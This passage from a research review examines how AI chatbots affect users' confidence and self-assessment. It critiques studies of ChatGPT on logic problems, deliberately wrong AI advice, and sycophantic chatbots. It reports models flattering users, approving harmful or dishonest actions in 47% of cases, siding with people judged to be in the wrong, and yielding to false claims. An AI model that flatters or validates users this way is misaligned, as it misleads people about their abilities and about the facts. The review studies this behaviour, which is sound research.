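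In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations of 100 rounds each, with 10,000 conversations per setting, and counted how often a rational user became at least 99% sure of something false. That almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot always said whatever best supported the user's latest opinion. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning users about sycophancy each reduced the problem. Even with both safeguards, false certainty was more common than with an impartial chatbot, because selective truths are hard to detect. Katyal and colleagues' auditor had a similar effect on real people, who had not been warned.

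### Metacognitive decoupling

Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* combines several of these ideas in one model that separates a person's output, understanding, self-assessed ability and calibration. "Metacognitive decoupling" means that with AI, output improves much more than understanding, self-assessment follows output, and calibration therefore gets worse or stops improving.

The best-supported claim is that AI can improve people's output more than their understanding. Koch cites a field experiment in which students did better at mathematics practice with a chatbot but worse afterwards without it. The claim that people judge their own ability by the output is conjecture. The main evidence offered for it is Fernandes and colleagues' study, which asked people about their joint performance with AI. Koch also cites an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's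 answers, and suggests that they may become more confident in their own understanding, but this is conjecture too. Another conjecture is that people who come to rely on AI lose the feedback they would need to judge how far their own skills have declined.

Koch leaves three propositions for others to test:

- AI will often improve output more than calibration, especially where work is easy to judge superficially but the reasoning behind it is hard to inspect.
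- Explanations that are merely fluent will raise confidence more than calibration, while explanations that show where the user's reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration.
- Tools that finish tasks without making people practise will produce larger immediate gains but weaker performance once the tool is gone.

Only the first two concern self-assessment. The model's prediction also depends on how accurately people judged themselves to begin with. If output raises self-assessment, people who were accurate or overconfident become less calibrated, but people who had underestimated themselves may become more accurate. Koch allows for different outcomes, and expects expertise, outside feedback and deliberate reflection to protect people. In the Beta example, each of these would lower *w*.

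### What each route predicts

Researchers can tell these routes apart more easily if they ask people separately about their performance with and without the assistant, and ask again after a break from it.

| Route | Estimate of unaided score | Estimate of joint score | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Too high before the test, lower once work begins | Too high when the output reads well but is wrong | Corrects itself within a few unaided tasks |
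| Self-credit | Too high, and rises with the number of joint successes | Roughly right | Stays too high until many unaided results come in |
| Missing errors | Much the same on average, but wrong if skill has changed, and poor at picking out likely failures | Roughly right | Improves only with unaided results |
| Praise | Too high, and rises with praise whatever the results | Too high | Falls as honest results replace the praise |
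| Correction | Closer to the truth, whether up or down | Closer to the truth | Lasts if skill stays the same |
| Humbling comparison | Too low | Roughly right | Stays too low while the person avoids working alone |

If fluency inflates people's self-assessments, the error should correct quickly, because difficulty returns as soon as the help stops. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which people felt they knew how zips and bicycles work but lost confidence when asked to explain them. Researchers could miss the fluency effect entirely if they ask people how they did only after an unaided test.

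The data so far don't clearly favour any of the routes to overestimation. In Maier and colleagues' fractions experiment, people underestimated their score on a six-question unaided test by 0.9 questions if they had practised without AI and by 0.5 if they had practised with a plain AI assistant, but the study's conditions did not differ reliably.

In the Beta model, a break alone doesn't change the worker's self-assessment, which changes only with new evidence. If the worker then works alone, succeeds 60% of the time and sees every result, the mean takes 190 tasks to fall back to 0.65 after full credit and 40 tasks after quarter credit.

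Real people may recover faster than the model predicts, since it gives old evidence as much weight as new. Katyal and colleagues' feedback affected people's confidence in later answers mostly early in the next block. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), people's confidence changed with their performance during a task but returned to about where it had started. But the good news in Zimmermann's intelligence-test experiment still affected people's estimates a month later, so the effects of praise might last longer than these short experiments suggest.

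Underestimating one's ability may be the hardest self-assessment error to recover from. In a model from *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021), overconfident people blame their surroundings when they fail, so they try new ones and learn more about themselves, while underconfident people can keep underestimating themselves. For example, someone who overrates their writing may cancel their chatbot subscription and soon find out how well they write alone, but someone who thinks they can't write without the chatbot has little reason to try.

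## Experiments with the assistant at hand

Many experiments on AI and self-assessment test people while they are still using the assistant. These experiments measure how well people judge their performance with it, and sometimes how well they judge the assistant itself. Few ask people how well they would do alone. In the two that asked this most directly, people's estimates of their unaided ability stayed the same or fell.

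### Logic problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. In the first, mentioned earlier, 246 people solved 20 logic problems, each shown next to a chat window running GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model from May 2024. People had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem, and they rated their confidence in each answer on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain".

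Before and after the test, participants estimated three scores out of 20: their own with ChatGPT, their own without it, and ChatGPT's by itself.

| Score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Own score alone | 11.64 | 11.61 | not measured |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

People overestimated their joint score with ChatGPT by an average of 3.5 points. Their average estimate was higher than the best actual score, which was 16. But they had expected to score nearly 16 before they saw any problems, so about 3 points of the overestimate were there from the start, and working with ChatGPT added only half a point.

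People were also poor at telling which answers were wrong. The area under the curve averaged 0.62, where 0.50 is chance. Average confidence was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this, because everyone in the experiment used it. Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants' results with those of 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in a study by Jansen and colleagues, and estimated that the AI users' bias was about twice as large. But the two studies were done at different times with different people.

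### The same test with a control group

The second experiment is more informative because it had its own control group. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 people, gave half of them ChatGPT, and offered everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their own score. They analysed the results of 452.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
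| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Area under the curve | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Average confidence, right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence, wrong answers | 83 | 73 |

The two groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount and were equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Based on the reported spreads, the true effect of ChatGPT on overestimation could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of 0.9 points to an increase of 0.7. The paper's title and abstract correctly stress that people overestimate themselves with AI, but on this test they did so just as much without it.

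By the slider ratings, the AI users seem, if anything, to have judged their own performance better than the control group did. Confidence averaged about 85 among AI users, who got 67% of their answers right, and about 75 in the control group, who got 49% right. If the slider positions are read as percentages, people were overconfident by 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without it. This comparison is rough because the slider had no percentages on it.

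ChatGPT may still have done some harm. People usually overestimate themselves less on easier tests, as in Moore and Healy's trivia quizzes, and ChatGPT made this test much easier. Yet overestimation barely changed, since scores rose by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. The reported correlations imply that people who scored about 13 without help estimated between 14 and 15, while AI users with that score estimated about 17. Some of this difference is regression to the mean, since a few of the people who scored 13 alone were lucky and would have had no reason to guess higher. A third group taking an easier test without AI would have shown whether the rest came from ChatGPT or from the higher scores.

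The groups may also have differed because Fernandes and colleagues excluded 5 people from the AI group and 43 from the control group, mostly for finishing too fast. People who rush through logic problems probably score badly. Excluding them made the control group look better calibrated than it was if they thought they had done well, or worse calibrated if they knew they were guessing.

The bonus doesn't seem to have helped, though it was only worth 50 pence. AI users overestimated by slightly more in the second experiment than in the first.

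### Misjudging the tool

In the first experiment, people thought ChatGPT would have scored 17.7 by itself, about 4 points more than the 13.65 it averaged over 100 runs. That mistake is large enough to explain their whole overestimate of the score they got with ChatGPT. They were roughly right that they had added nothing to ChatGPT's own score. On average, they thought they did 1.2 points worse with ChatGPT than it would have done alone, and the actual difference was 0.7 points.

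Participants' accounts of how they used the chatbot fit this reading. Fifty-nine percent described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Someone who does that and believes ChatGPT gets 17 or 18 problems right should expect to get about 17 right themselves.

The average of 17.7 needs some care because its standard deviation (8.65) is too large for answers between 0 and 20. A few people must have typed impossible numbers. But the overestimate itself seems real, because people who scored exactly 14 or exactly 16 gave answers with an ordinary spread, averaging 17.7 and 18.0 respectively.

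The control group is a bigger problem for this explanation, because those people had no tool to misjudge and overestimated themselves by just as much. The test itself may be responsible. Its wrong options are meant to look plausible, so people may accept a wrong answer equally readily whether they or ChatGPT came up with it. They would then misjudge the tool and themselves for the same reason.

People's estimates of how they would score without ChatGPT barely changed, from 11.64 to 11.61. If they had been taking credit for the chatbot's work, that figure should have gone up. It was also lower than the 13.62 that the control group in the second experiment estimated after working alone. The comparison is loose, since one group was imagining a test and the other had just taken it, but it provides no evidence that an hour with ChatGPT makes people think they are better at logic.

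We can't tell how accurate the 11.6 was because, unlike people in the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, nobody in the AI group took a test without help.

These results depend heavily on the accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old model, which got 68% of the problems right. A current model would presumably get nearly all of them right. People who copied its answers and still expected a score of 17 would then underestimate their scores instead of overestimating them, even though their habit of trusting the chatbot would be the same.

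### Does the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappear?

In its ordinary sense, the Dunning–Kruger effect persisted with AI in both experiments, although Fernandes and colleagues report that it "ceased to exist with AI". In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The second experiment found the same kind of difference among AI users, though it was smaller than in the control group.

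The claim rests on a statistical model instead. It gives each person a skill, θ, and assumes that

share of problems right = Φ(θ)

share they think they got right = Φ((θ + bias)/σ)

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. When σ is above 1, people's estimates differ less than their skills do, which is the same idea as a *b* below 1 in the earlier gap formula. When σ is 1, estimates follow skill closely and everyone is simply too optimistic by the same amount.

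| | σ with ChatGPT | σ without |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (compared with Jansen and colleagues' sample) | 1.01 | 1.78 |
| Second experiment (own control group) | 1.13 | 1.53 |

Fernandes and colleagues conclude from a σ close to 1 that the effect is absent among AI users. But ChatGPT also narrowed the spread of scores. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of scores was 3.59 without ChatGPT and 2.44 with it, while that of estimates fell less, from 4.14 to 3.16. Because the model applies the same bias to everyone in a group, it attributes most differences between people's estimates to differences in skill. σ therefore falls when scores narrow more than estimates do, even if nobody has become better at judging themselves.

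The narrow range of scores also makes the usual plot by quarters unreliable. So many AI users tied in the first experiment that the "bottom quarter" contained 110 people and the "top quarter" contained 22, who all scored 16. Because the two groups' scores were so close, their overestimation had less room to differ.

A fairer comparison is how much overestimation falls for each extra point of score. The correlations and spreads in the second experiment imply a drop of about 0.71 points in the control group and 0.56 among AI users. The pattern was somewhat weaker among AI users, but most of it remained.

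Using ChatGPT also changes what a low score means. People who score low without it are mostly those who find these problems hard, while people who score low with it may have overruled a correct answer or got one of the chatbot's worse replies. Fernandes and colleagues never measured how well the AI users could reason by themselves, so their data can't show whether unskilled people are unaware of their lack of skill when they have help. They make a similar point, that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how they had done.

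### People who say they understand AI

Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their work with it more. They used a 31-item questionnaire, which also asked people to rate their ability to appraise AI critically and their practical use of it. Technical understanding correlated 0.21 with overestimation in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. In the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above average on technical understanding overestimated by roughly 0.8 points more than the average person.

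The effect appeared in both experiments, but it is small. I would not conclude much from it about AI literacy, because the questionnaire measures only what people say they know.

Someone who generally rates themselves highly will claim to understand AI and also claim a high score. Self-rated technical understanding had almost no correlation with actual scores (−0.06 and −0.04), so people who claimed more of it weren't getting more out of ChatGPT. The control group never filled in the questionnaire, so it's unclear whether the same people would overestimate themselves just as much without AI. A test of what people know about chatbots, given to both groups, would be much more useful.

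### When the advice is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined a different part of metacognition, deciding whether one knows enough to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had picked because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

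The table shows the share of questions on which people said "I don't know", left the answer blank or typed nonsense. Where money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| Experiment | People | Advice | No money at stake: without AI / with AI | Money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% / 6% | – |
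| 1b | 310 | On request, stored | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request, stored | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, stored | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Shown automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

The effect is large and appeared in every experiment. Across the last three, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. People were more careful when money was at stake. In the third experiment, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when there was no money at stake.

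Only the second experiment measured people's confidence. With no money at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% right, which is close to perfect calibration if the scale is read as percentages. People with AI averaged 76 and got 10% right, so they were overconfident by about 66 points. When money was at stake, they were still overconfident by about 56 points.

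Most of this result follows from the choice of questions. Suppose someone accepts whatever the chatbot says and is always 76% confident in it. Without changing their behavior, they would be overconfident by 66 points if the chatbot were right 10% of the time, perfectly calibrated if it were right 76% of the time, and underconfident by 19 points if it were right 95% of the time.

So the design can't show how well calibrated people are in ordinary use, where the chatbot is usually right and saying "I don't know" less often may be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They also tried some of the questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which were often right except on the hardest question. They never asked people how they would have done without the AI, so the extra confidence may have been confidence in the tool. The experiments do show that people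 rarely consider whether a question is the sort a chatbot can answer correctly.

### What makes people trust an answer

People do learn that an assistant is unreliable if someone tells them when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who found out the right answers adjusted their reliance on a chatbot to how reliable it was, but only partly. Even with feedback, an unhelpful chatbot persuaded participants 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer. Reliance fell to about chance level (21%) only when participants had started out very confident and had repeatedly seen that the chatbot was unhelpful. In trials without feedback, chatbots changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time and of confident participants 44% of the time.

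That fits the earlier experiments on outcome feedback and suggests that the errors in the logic and film experiments might shrink if people could see their results, though people often can't see their results outside the laboratory.

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by how it looks. *What large language models know and what people think they know*, by Steyvers and colleagues, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and found that people tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Steyvers's university, UC Irvine (2025), reported that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

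Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their decisions whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or explained nothing (5.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale in all three groups). Their confidence was only a little over a tenth of a point higher when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong. The two results are compatible, since the earlier one concerns the length of an explanation and this one its type.

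People's confidence also depends on whether the AI agrees with them. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a voice assistant, people became much more confident when the assistant confirmed their diagnosis. When it contradicted them, those who kept their own diagnosis lost only 0.36 points of confidence, and those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Switching is reasonable if the assistant is good at diagnosis, but disagreement is also a sign that the case is hard, and the people who switched don't seem to have taken that into account.

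All of these studies measured confidence in an answer or a decision. Someone can trust a chatbot's answer about turtles far too much and still judge accurately how much they know about the subject.

### Confidence in oneself

Two studies come closer to measuring self-assessment, and their results seem to conflict. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see advice from GPT-4, and those who asked for it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people got advice, and those who did became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

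Random assignment makes this good evidence that the advice raised people's confidence. It is less clear what they became more confident about. Participants in the first study answered the question "How confident were you in planning this event?", which could be read as including or excluding the AI's help. A person with a detailed plan in front of them could reasonably answer "very" and still doubt that they could have written it alone.

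The plans were also worse than they looked. The researchers had removed a key step from each piece of advice. People who chose to use the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. A user who judges a plan by its length would think it had improved.

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with GPT-4.1 in half an hour. Before each message to the chatbot, the writers rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own, and how much they trusted the chatbot to help.

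Confidence in working alone fell by 0.115 points per message, while trust in the chatbot rose by 0.111. Writers sent between four and five messages on average, so the average fall in confidence was about half a point. The fall was concentrated in a minority of writers. Between the start and the end, confidence dropped by at least two points for 27.5% of writers and rose by as much for 4.0%. For another 10.9%, it dropped and then recovered.

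The contrast between 27.5% and 4.0% exaggerates the trend because writers started at about 6 out of 7 on average, and nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can go up by two points. There was also no group that wrote without a chatbot, and half an hour of timed essay writing may be enough to lower anyone's confidence. So the fall suggests the humbling comparison described earlier but doesn't establish it.

Writers whose confidence fell asked the chatbot to edit their text more often than those whose confidence held steady. Writers whose confidence recovered asked for feedback on their own writing more often than those whose confidence kept falling. Writers who have lost faith in a draft may simply be more inclined to let the chatbot edit it, so these differences don't show that asking for feedback protects confidence.

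Colombatto and colleagues may have found a rise in confidence, and Park and colleagues a fall, because they worded their questions differently. A writer can feel more confident about an essay written with a chatbot but less confident about writing one alone, and both judgments can be correct. We can't tell from either result whether people became more accurate about their unaided ability. A writer whose self-rating drops from 6 to 5 may have been overconfident before or underconfident afterwards, and we could only find out which by testing them without the chatbot.

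### Changing what the user sees

If people judge answers by how they look, designers could change how chatbots present them. Steyvers argues in the UC Irvine release that when a chatbot's wording reflects the model's confidence, people judge its reliability more accurately and are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This approach is more promising than most of the calibration training described earlier, because the wording gives people new information about each answer.

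In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests using software to find and highlight these inconsistencies. This would not help when a wrong answer is internally consistent.

Both remedies are meant to improve people's judgement of the tool, and a better-calibrated tool doesn't necessarily produce better-calibrated people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people's calibration error (the *C* in the Brier score) fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041, after they worked with an overly cautious AI, but not after they worked with a well-calibrated one.

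## Experiments that vary the assistant's praise and agreement

Researchers can easily vary praise and agreement because a few lines of instructions can make the same chatbot flatter people or argue with them. In one set of experiments, flattering chatbots made people rate themselves more highly after a brief conversation. But when other researchers repeated the flattery 12 times over three weeks, people's self-ratings ended up about the same as with a neutral chatbot. None of this research compared people's opinion of their own ability with a test of that ability.

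### How much chatbots flatter people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. When someone asked for advice on a personal problem, human advisers who took a clear position approved of what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher. They seem to mean 48 percentage points, because their chart shows differences from the human rate. The models' rate would then be about 87%.

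That figure excludes most of the models' replies because they neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies counted. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in various ways.

Two newer sources cover other kinds of flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a series of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of how seven models responded when a user kept insisting on something false.

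| Behaviour | Models | Rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving of what an advice-seeker did or planned | 11 (Cheng and colleagues) | about 87% | People: 39% |
| Siding with someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong | 11 (Cheng and colleagues) | 51% | Reddit users: 0%, by selection |
| Approving of harmful or dishonest actions | 11 (Cheng and colleagues) | 47% | – |
| Agreeing with an opinion the user has stated | GPT-5.4-mini (Naveed and Fain) | 72–80% | No leaning: 50% |
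| Giving kinder feedback when the user says "I wrote" the work | GPT-5.4-mini (Naveed and Fain) | 80% | No leaning: 50% |
| Clearing both sides of the same quarrel | GPT-5.4-mini (Naveed and Fain) | 25% | – |
| Affirming a false claim the user keeps repeating | 7 (Hedrih) | 0.08–12.3% | – |

The kinder feedback matters most for self-assessment. Naveed and Fain had the model comment on the same arguments, poems and mathematical work with and without a remark from the user about the work. When the two comments differed in tone, the one given after "I wrote" was more positive 80% of the time, and the one given after "I really like" was more positive 95% of the time. "I did not write" made little difference (46%). So the charity worker from the first section would probably get a more honest opinion of a draft by not saying whose it is.

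Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in flattery over time.

### One conversation about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total, reported in the preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another group's. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

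Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control group's, while the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Validation also made people 4.04 points more certain of their views. The chatbot without instructions, which is the closest to ordinary use, did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise summarize the research as finding that standard models have no effect on political attitudes.

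The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Although a few minutes of talking about politics can't have made anyone more intelligent, the higher ratings don't by themselves show that people judged themselves less accurately, because nobody tested their intelligence or empathy.

A higher self-rating after praise may not show that people changed their minds about themselves. Someone who has just heard that their views are insightful may rate themselves higher because they are in a good mood, or because they guess that the researchers expect it. Ratings are easy to influence when no money depends on their accuracy. Even with money at stake, the students in Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli's quiz experiment overstated their chances.

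The third experiment separated praise from one-sided information. Chatbots supported or opposed people's views, either with facts or without them. With facts, the sycophantic chatbot made views more extreme than the disagreeable one did. Without facts, the two chatbots' effects did not differ. Validation alone therefore seems to have had little effect on people's views, though it did make the conversations more enjoyable. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, the choice of evidence also mattered more than praise. If self-assessment works the same way, a chatbot that lists only a draft's strengths could mislead the writer more than one that calls the draft brilliant.

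### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on quarrels. In the first two, people imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that defended or criticized that person's behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

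| Experiment | People | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for a single reply or conversation. They were about the same whether the reply was warm or neutral, and whether people thought it came from an AI or a person. In messages to the other party in the quarrel, 75% of people who got the critical response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one.

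The experiments had no neutral chatbot. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, the comparison chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.04-point gap could therefore come from flattery making people feel more in the right, from criticism making them feel less so, or from both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a fair reason, but without one we don't know how much flattery changes people's minds compared with ordinary advice.

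Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by using a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

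Feeling more in the right is also different from being badly calibrated, because a quarrel rarely has a correct answer to check people's confidence against. Participants rated how right they had been, not how sure they were, so someone who moved from 4 to 5 may just think a little better of their own behaviour.

The imagined quarrels did have a rough standard for who was right, the verdict of Reddit users, and the sycophantic replies moved people away from it. But Cheng and colleagues had picked quarrels in which GPT-4o contradicted that verdict, just as Marcoccia and colleagues chose film questions that the AI got wrong. Both experiments therefore show how far people follow bad advice when they get it, but not how often they get it.

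Researchers could ask each person in a real quarrel how likely a neutral panel would be to side with them. The panel can side with only one person, so the two answers should add up to 100%. If both people consulted a flattering chatbot and each came away 70% sure, they would be overconfident by 20 points on average, and researchers could measure this without knowing who was right. This could well happen, since GPT-5.4-mini cleared both sides in a quarter of the quarrels that Naveed and Fain tested. But someone could be overconfident about one quarrel and still judge their own writing or arithmetic accurately.

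### With a chatbot and without one

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is better suited to judging ordinary use, because it included people who had no chatbot. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions, from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then had no chat, chatted with an ordinary chatbot, or chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

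The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings, which brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the opposite. Even the more sycophantic chatbot, with a bias of 59 points, did not leave people further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbots' useful information outweighed their flattery.

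In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and raised people's confidence in their decisions by 0.14, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified. Comparing the two figures can't establish whether calibration improved, because a standard deviation of accuracy and a standard deviation of confidence are different units. People also rated decisions they had made with help, not their unaided ability.

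Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an ordinary one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 82% of questions, the ordinary version on 60% and the strongly sycophantic version on 9%. All four versions did about equally well on questions without such pressure.

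They then had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. People became more confident in their opinions, by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the increase did not differ reliably between versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 4% with the ordinary one and 10% with the strongly sycophantic one, so greater sycophancy did not consistently make these drops rarer.

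People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, at 3.73 versus 4.26 for trust and 3.76 versus 4.41 for satisfaction. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less and thought it less useful. Chatbots may already flatter about as much as most people like, which would give companies little reason to add or remove flattery.

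In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails each, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones. They wrote a first draft alone, got feedback from the chatbot at least twice, and then revised the draft themselves. An AI grader scored both drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points, depending on the chatbot version, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ reliably between versions.

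This experiment comes close to testing how praise affects self-assessment, because the first draft measures what each person can do alone. But Naveed and Fain report only the quality of the emails, without the writers' own estimates of it. If they had also asked people to guess the first draft's score before and after the feedback, they could have seen whether praise made the guesses less accurate.

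### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test of repeated exposure. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's behaviour was questionable, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

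At the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves against the average person 0.06 standard deviations more favourably than people who used the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Based on the reported *p*-value, the true effect could plausibly range from a decrease of about 0.05 to an increase of about 0.17. Even an increase of 0.17 would be small compared with the better-than-average effect itself, which Zell and colleagues put at 0.78. Weak evidence suggested that users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves more favourably against specific people in their lives (0.11), but that difference could also be due to chance.

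People's certainty about their views stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, and it was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. If the effects of flattery accumulated, people should have become surer of themselves from session to session. The sycophantic chatbot did make people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, among other effects, so the lack of change in self-ratings doesn't mean that people ignored it.

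This makes it less likely that the boost Rathje and colleagues found builds up with use. The boost may be a passing mood, or it may depend on the comparison, since flattery will seem to have a larger effect when a flattering chatbot is compared with a disagreeable one than with a neutral one. But the trial tested approval of personal choices, not praise for people's work. Someone whose drafts a chatbot always praises could take that as evidence that they write well, but being told 12 times that they were right to cancel on a friend gives them no such evidence.

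*Tailored to you* (2026) varied how much a chatbot adapted to the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such personalization may make sycophancy worse. Some people used a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, some used one that drew on their survey answers, and a control group used one without personalization. By the fifth session, neither kind of personalization had affected people's general self-efficacy, their belief that they can cope with whatever comes up. That belief is much broader than an estimate of how well they would do on a particular task, so it could stay the same even if someone came to overrate their writing.

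## Experiments that take the assistant away

To find out whether an assistant changes how people judge their own ability, researchers have to remove it, ask people how well they expect to do without it, and then test them. If the results differ from those of people who never had the assistant, the difference is carry-over, an effect that remains after the assistant is removed.

Researchers need to ask people how well they expect to do without the assistant and then test them without it, because practising with an assistant can also change their skill. They must ask before the test, because working without help can quickly correct a mistaken impression of one's ability.

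### Web search came first

Psychologists studied this question with search engines before chatbots were widely used. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) reported nine experiments in which some people looked up questions such as how a zip works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although what they had found did not help explain the new topics. The experiments did not check these ratings against a test of how well people could explain the topics.

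Ward (2021), in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own*, reported eight experiments with 1,917 people. Some answered general knowledge questions with Google and others from memory. The Google users became more confident in their own memory, and they predicted that they would know more in future without the internet's help. Ward thinks this happens because online search is so quick and seamless that people don't notice what they didn't know.

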